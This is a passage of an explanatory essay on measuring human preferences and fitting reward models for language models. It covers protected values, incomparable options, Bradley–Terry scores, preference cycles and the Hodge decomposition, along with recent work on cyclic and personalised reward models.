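In 1997, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term *protected values* for values that people say they wouldn't give up for any benefit. Someone may object to clearing an old forest, for example, whatever the economic gain. Baron and Spranca found that people with protected values tended to care less about quantity, so they saw destroying a small part as about as bad as destroying a large one. This doesn't fit a lexicographic ranking, in which saving more of the forest would always be better.

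People may object to making the comparison at all. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied such *taboo trade-offs* in a 2000 experiment about a hospital administrator who could either save a child who needed a liver transplant or save the hospital a million dollars. Participants thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he chose to save the child. When he had to choose between two children who both needed transplants, long deliberation improved their opinion of him. So people may refuse a trade-off because they believe a decent person wouldn't consider it, and their refusal doesn't reveal how they rank the outcomes.

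Many refusals weaken under closer questioning. Baron and Leshner found in 2000 that people became less likely to call a value absolute after thinking of counterexamples. People also accepted harm to a protected value more readily if the harm was small or unlikely and the benefit was large. Someone who accepts a small enough risk to a value gives it a large but finite weight, which is consistent with continuity. But the questioning could also have changed people's minds, or worn down their resistance, as may have happened when Lichtenstein and Slovic argued with their students about preference reversals. It is unclear, then, whether the first or last answer should count as the person's preference.

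### When someone has to choose

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that utility functions leave out *incommensurable values*, which people can't measure on a common scale. In the paper's example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. Any utility function ranks one option higher or ranks them equally, so it can at best approximate such preferences. The paper cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences like these.

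They propose modelling decisions in three steps. A person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and finally decides. The second step may leave some pairs of options unranked. Computers could represent these pairs by giving each option a range of utilities instead of one number, like the 15 to 25 years that patient A was worth.

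Whoever allocates the kidney must still choose. Leaving it unused would be worse for both patients, and as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients are not indifferent even if the person deciding is. A hospital could settle on a rate of 10 years per dependent and rank every patient by a single number. That ranking wouldn't contradict any preference of the person who accepts rates between 5 and 15.

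But having to choose doesn't create a preference. If each dependent counts as 7 years, patient A scores 17 and patient B gets the kidney, but if each counts as 12, A scores 22 and gets it instead. Both rates are consistent with all of this person's preferences, so the hospital needs another basis for its decision, such as how long each patient has waited or a lottery.

How researchers treat indecision can also decide the outcome of a vote. In an invented example from McElfresh and colleagues, 16 people must choose between X and Y, and X wins by 10 votes to 6. When the same people may decline to choose, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. If each undecided vote counts as half a vote for each option, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5. An engineer who fits a reward only to the forced choices would favor X and would not learn that almost half of the voters were undecided.

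## Pooled comparisons of language-model answers

Engineers who train language models combine many more votes than a hospital committee does. They usually fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons of possible answers, then train the model to write answers that get high rewards. A poor fit could mean that individual people's comparisons don't follow a single ranking, or that different people don't share the same reward function.

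### What the fitted scores represent

The reward function usually consists of a pretrained language model, which converts the prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and a small final layer, which converts the embedding into a score. Training adjusts the reward function so that its scores make the pooled choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what this search finds when no scores fit exactly. For each pair of answers, let p be the share of people who choose one of them and q the share that the scores predict. The mismatch between them is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

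KL(p,q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The mismatch is 0 when q = p and positive otherwise. With enough data, the fitted scores minimize the average mismatch, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

The scores therefore depend on which pairs people see. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. If the engineers never ask people to compare A with C, the scores A = 2 log 2, B = log 2 and C = 0 fit the remaining choices perfectly. These scores predict that people would choose A over C 80 per cent of the time, but people would actually choose C two thirds of the time. If the engineers leave out the comparison of A with B instead, B gets the highest score, and if they leave out the comparison of B with C, C gets the highest score.

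Asking about every pair equally often doesn't guarantee a sensible result either. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe an earlier finding that the fitted scores rank options in the same order as the *Borda count*, which is based on each option's average share of the vote against the others. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it averages 60 per cent. B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so it averages 70. B therefore gets the highest score, and the model predicts that about 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, though only 40 per cent do. Without C in the data, A would have come first.

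A perfect fit can also result from how engineers built the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores with a perfect fit always exist if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two separate random draws. Suppose engineers take one answer from a strong language model and one from a weak model, then record the strong model's answer as the winner without asking anyone. An answer that the strong model writes 30 per cent of the time and the weak model 10 per cent of the time gets a score of log 3. These scores fit the data exactly but represent nobody's preferences.

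### Adding up log-odds round a loop

If p is the share of people who choose A over B, the log-odds are W(A,B) = log(p/(1 − p)). In the Bradley–Terry model, these are differences between scores, so they cancel when we go round a loop:

W(A,B) + W(B,C) + W(C,A) = (u_A − u_B) + (u_B − u_C) + (u_C − u_A) = 0

Dong and colleagues call the left-hand side the *cycle sum*. If it isn't 0, no scores can fit all three pairs. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, the odds for every pair are 2 to 1 and the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

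Researchers have to estimate the log-odds from a limited number of answers. With 100 independent answers per pair, a cycle sum of 2.08 has a standard error of about 0.37, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But many pairs in language-model data have only one label, which is too few to estimate each pair's log-odds separately. Researchers have to group similar language-model answers first, and the result of the test depends on which answers they treat as similar.

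A cycle sum can be nonzero even when majorities don't form a cycle. Suppose the log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and −0.9 for C over A. People then choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C 69 per cent and A over C 71 per cent, so all three majorities agree with the ranking ABC. But the cycle sum is 0.9, so no scores fit exactly. These answers violate only strong stochastic transitivity, which requires people to choose A over C at least as often as A over B.

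The *Hodge decomposition* measures how far such answers are from any set of scores. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, use it to split the log-odds into a rankable part and a cyclic part. With N answers and log-odds for every pair, the calculation is:

score of i = [W(i,1) + W(i,2) + … + W(i,N)] / N, where W(i,i) = 0

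rankable part of W(i,j) = score of i − score of j

cyclic part of W(i,j) = W(i,j) − rankable part

In the example, A has a score of (1.0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63, B has −0.07 and C has −0.57.

| Pair | Log-odds | Rankable part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B over C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C over A | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| Sum of squares | 2.45 | 2.18 | 0.27 |

The rankable part sums to 0 around the loop, so the cyclic part contains the whole cycle sum of 0.9. The squares of the two parts together sum to the same total as the squared log-odds, and the cyclic part is 0.27/2.45, or 11 per cent, of that total. When each answer beats the next one in the cycle two thirds of the time, all three scores are 0 and the cyclic part is 100 per cent.

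Bradley–Terry fitting gives slightly different scores because it minimises the mismatch in probabilities instead of log-odds. In this example, its gaps between neighbouring answers are 0.70 and 0.52, compared with 0.70 and 0.50 from the log-odds fit. Okahara and colleagues warn that the two methods' scores can differ however carefully researchers choose the pairs.

Ten answers have 45 pairs, and the rankable part uses nine free numbers, which leaves 36 for the cyclic part. Random error in the estimates therefore produces a cyclic part even when scores fit perfectly, so an 11 per cent cyclic share means little without a margin of error. The cycle sum of 0.9 would be about 2.4 standard errors from 0 with 100 comparisons per pair, but only about one with 20. Okahara and colleagues estimate this uncertainty directly and also calculate the probability that some ranking fits, but their real data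 come from contests between animals.

### Cycles that nobody has

In the 18th century, the French mathematician Condorcet noticed that a majority can have cyclic preferences even if every voter has a ranking. Suppose the people comparing three answers (the annotators) are split equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. Then two thirds of them choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. This is the same cycle as that of the supervisor who used these three rankings on different days of the week.

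The pooled shares can't show which of several explanations is correct. To find out, researchers would have to ask each person about all three pairs and then repeat the questions on another day.

| What the annotators are like | One person's answers to all three pairs on one day | The same person and pair on another day |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups, each with its own fixed ranking | Never a cycle | Always the same answer |
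| Everyone switches between the three rankings from day to day | Never a cycle | A different answer 44% of the time |
| Everyone has the cycle but answers wrongly a third of the time | A cycle a third of the time | A different answer 44% of the time |

If the annotators belong to three groups, each person's preferences fit a ranking, but no single reward fits everyone's. If every annotator has the same cyclic preferences, no ranking fits even one person's. When each pair is labeled only once, each time by a different person, all three explanations predict the same two-thirds shares, so the labels can't show which is correct.

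Pooled comparisons can have a cycle sum other than 0 even when everyone who reads the answers ranks them in the same order. Suppose half of the annotators have scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half click at random. Pooling them gives 69 per cent for A over B, 69 per cent for B over C and 74 per cent for A over C. The cycle sum is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05 = 0.55. An engineer who saw only the pooled data might conclude that people's preferences are too complex for a scalar reward, when the cause is careless labelling.

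### Types of people that pairs cannot reveal

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, researchers cannot recover groups of annotators with different preferences from pooled pairwise comparisons alone and need rankings of at least three answers.

Two populations can have different preferences but give the same pooled two-way comparisons. In one population, half of the people rank three answers ABC and the other half rank them CBA. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so collecting more pooled comparisons wouldn't distinguish them. But B is nobody's first or last choice in the first population, which makes it a natural compromise. In the second, a third of the people put B first and a third put it last. Asking each person to rank all three answers would reveal the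 difference.

The limit applies when researchers can't link the comparisons that one person makes. If they can, two pairs per person are enough to tell the two populations in this example apart. In the population with two groups, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. In the population with six rankings, only a third of the people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. Engineers therefore lose information when they pool labels from a dataset that records who gave each one.

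### What a richer representation changes

Dong and colleagues examine how the embedding affects the fit. A reward function has to give the same score to any two answers with the same embedding. A coarse embedding merges many answers that a rich one would keep apart, and this can hide a cycle in the preferences.

They illustrate this with three answers that have two yes-or-no features, y₁ = (1,0), y₂ = (0,1) and y₃ = (1,1). People choose y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃, and y₃ over y₁, each two thirds of the time. If the embedding contains only the first feature, y₁ and y₃ look identical, so their comparisons with y₂ are pooled. y₁ beats y₂ two thirds of the time and y₃ beats it one third of the time, which averages to an even split. Equal scores represent that split perfectly, and the cycle is hidden. If the embedding contains both features, all three answers are distinct and the cycle reappears.

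Now let p be the true share for a pair, p̃ the average share over all pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from it, and q the share that the reward predicts. Dong and colleagues prove that the average mismatch splits exactly into two parts:

average KL(p,q) = average KL(p,p̃) + average KL(p̃,q)

They call the first term on the right the *embedding loss*, the information lost by merging answers, and the other term the *agreement cost*, the remaining failure of scores to fit. A richer embedding lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost. In the example, the mismatch of 0.057 for each pair of different answers is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two.

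The total is the same in both cases, which suggests a limit on the trade-off. If a richer embedding keeps all the information in a coarser one, the final layer can give equal scores to any answers the coarser embedding merged, so the best possible total can't get worse. Dong and colleagues conclude that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal, but a richer embedding can do worse only if training fails to find the best scores, or if it fits noise and so predicts poorly on new data.

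They tested the idea on simulated annotators and on three sets of human data: ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi, and judgements of chatbot dialogues. In every case, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they increased the number of dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number. For reward models, they fitted one score to each group of merged answers by gradient descent, which improves the scores in small steps. Perfectly fitted scores can't produce a rising total, so at least part of the rise must come from the fitting or the evaluation.

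In the joke and sushi data, the researchers calculated each person's comparisons from that person's own ratings or ranking, so no individual could have had a cycle. The poor fit in those data must come from pooling people or from estimating their shares from a limited sample. The dialogue data consist of direct comparisons, so individuals could have had cycles there.

Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the embedding and the reward together would eventually produce a good embedding. In their model, answers with high rewards become more common after each round of training. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the number of cycles is guaranteed to fall, and that the process can stop changing only when all the remaining answers have the same reward. They call this degenerate because the reward no longer ranks anything. But a system that had learned to write only its highest-scoring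 answers would also meet that condition, so the result alone doesn't show that training has failed. In simulations over ten rounds, however, the total mismatch rose.

### Reward models with a cyclic part

If scores can't fit the choices, an engineer can add a term that represents cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, do this with a model that gives each answer a score and a position. In the simplest version, the position is a point on a circle, and

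log-odds of i over j = u_i − u_j + k × sin(angle of j − angle of i)

where k can depend on the prompt. Put A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and give them equal scores. With k = 0.8, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are each 0.8 × 0.87, or about log 2, which gives the cycle at two thirds.

An earlier method, the General Preference Model, uses only the positions. On a circle, an answer beats those up to 180 degrees ahead of it, so no fourth point can beat all three of these answers. The General Preference Model needs more dimensions to represent an answer that everyone prefers, and Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are cycles for which it cannot represent one. Their own model represents such an answer by giving it a higher score.

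The models were trained on the same set of comparisons and tested on RewardBench 2, which asks a reward model to pick the best of four answers. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, using the better result where there were two versions.

| Starting language model | Bradley–Terry scores | Positions only | Scores and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

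The combined model beat Bradley–Terry by 1.70 and 0.85 percentage points. Huang and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. When they removed one component at a time from the combined model, average accuracy changed by similar amounts, falling by up to 1.14 points in nine of twelve tests and rising by up to 0.58 points in the other three.

These gains are not evidence that people have cyclic preferences. A model that uses only scores could get every best-of-four question right by giving the best answer the highest score. The benchmark also includes mathematics and factual questions, which have right and wrong answers. To show that the cyclic part represents something about people, researchers would have to test it on triples of answers in which people had compared every pair, and check whether it predicted new choices better than scores did.

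The fitted positions don't isolate cycles either. They represent pure cycles only if their average is the centre of the circle, but in one of the trained models it was (0.13, −0.51), which is far from the centre. When the average is off-centre, an answer's sine terms don't cancel out over all its rivals, so some answers have an overall advantage that a score could have represented. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the model may have captured some of the ranking.

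They also used the reward models to train a language model and had language models judge its answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, GPT-4-Turbo chose the trained model's answers 46.8 per cent of the time when training used the combined model and a new training method, and 40.9 per cent of the time when it used Bradley–Terry scores and an older method. Because both the reward and the training method changed, the cyclic part may account for only some of the difference. Huang and colleagues checked how well the GPT judges agreed with people, but the win rates measure GPT-4-Turbo's choices.

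### Twenty-one reasons for choosing an answer

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for the separate qualities behind people's choices. They took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and asked GPT-4o to suggest why each person had preferred the chosen answer. GPT-4o then grouped the 4,469 different reasons it had produced into 230 categories. The 21 categories that each applied to at least 1 per cent of the choices covered more than 89 per cent of the original reasons.

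The most common reasons for a choice were clarity (48 per cent of choices), thoroughness (39 per cent), accuracy (29 per cent) and conciseness (15 per cent). A choice could have several reasons. Preferences also varied by topic, with humour and originality mattering more for questions about the arts than about programming.

The researchers compare the categories to a mathematical basis, a small set of directions that can be combined to build all the others. But the 89 per cent figure is a share of GPT-4o's labels and doesn't show how much of people's behaviour the categories predict. The number of categories, 21, depends on the 1 per cent cutoff and on how GPT-4o grouped the labels. Thoroughness and conciseness might be opposite ends of a single dimension, and "clarity" combines 474 different reasons that could belong to several dimensions.

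To check the labels, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 tasks. Each task showed a question, two answers and which one someone else had preferred, and the person selected possible reasons for that preference from a list. They selected the reason GPT-4o had written more than 70 per cent of the time, and "other reason" only 8 per cent. Three language models, given the same tasks, selected GPT-4o's reason more than 90 per cent of the time, but this mainly shows that language models agree with one another. The human answers are better evidence that the reasons are plausible. However, these people were explaining someone else's choice after the fact. Even the kidney study's participants, who explained their own choices, couldn't say exactly how much each feature counted.

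A single overall score can hide how much a model's rank varies by category. When Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked language models using only the choices labelled with conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first, GPT-4 fell from first overall to third, and PaLM 2 fell from sixth to fourteenth. The overall ranking would therefore be a poor guide for a user who mainly wants short answers.

### Testing whether people need their own reward

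A stricter way to count dimensions is to see whether extra ones help to predict choices that the computer hasn't seen. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, do this by dividing each person's reward into a shared part and a personal part:

reward for person u = e · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here e is the answer's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model. V contains a few directions in embedding space, w̄ is a list of weights on those directions that everyone shares, and δ_u is person u's adjustment to those weights. A personal weight can be negative, so one person can like what another dislikes. Setting every δ_u to 0 leaves one shared reward, so comparing accuracy with and without the personal adjustments shows how much they contribute.

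The researchers used two datasets that record who made each comparison. They took 200 English-speaking users, who made a median of 225 comparisons, from Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 people in five countries. They took another 1,029 users, who made far fewer comparisons each, from PRISM, which collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on questions about values.

On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64.0 per cent of new choices correctly. The shared direction raised this to about 67 per cent, and the personal adjustments changed it by −0.07 percentage points (standard deviation 0.19). The result was the same on PRISM, where a person's own reward predicted their choices no better than another person's reward did. The gain therefore came from adapting the reward to the whole group.

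The results didn't improve when Eldagla and colleagues looked only at the 37 Community Alignment users with at least 250 comparisons, or when they removed the penalty that keeps personal adjustments small. They also fitted adjustments for 60 people whose data they had left out at first. With five comparisons per person, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the shared reward alone, because the adjustments fitted noise.

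The method can find personal differences if they are large enough. Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users whose tastes led them to give opposite answers to many of the same questions. One shared direction predicted 52 per cent of these users' choices, while personal directions predicted 91 per cent. The researchers also added a strong disagreement between two groups of people to the real PRISM data, which raised accuracy from 54 to 83 per cent. PRISM therefore contains enough comparisons to reveal a disagreement of that size, though the method could still have missed weaker ones.

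An earlier method, LoRe, had seemed to predict people's choices much more accurately. Eldagla and colleagues traced this to an error in the published code, which stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list with brackets and quotation marks. LoRe could therefore identify the rejected answer from its punctuation. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98 to 59 per cent. Testing on new data had not revealed the problem because the new comparisons contained the same brackets.

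The 21 categories are compatible with the single shared direction, because a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions can combine clarity, accuracy, humour and many other features, each with a fixed weight. Giving different people different weights did not help.

People may still want different things from a language model. The embeddings came from a reward model trained to produce one score for everyone, and this training may have discarded features on which people disagree. Personal weights can't recover a difference that the embeddings have lost. Adding disagreement to PRISM didn't test for this loss, because the researchers added it directly to the embeddings.

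The shared reward also mispredicts about a third of the Community Alignment choices, and it isn't clear how many of those any reward could have predicted. Researchers could find out by asking people the same questions again. If people repeated their own answers only 56 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, no reward function could predict more than about 67 per cent of their choices. If people repeated their answers 90 per cent of the time, a perfect model of each person could predict at least 90 per cent, so the shared reward would be getting many predictable choices wrong.
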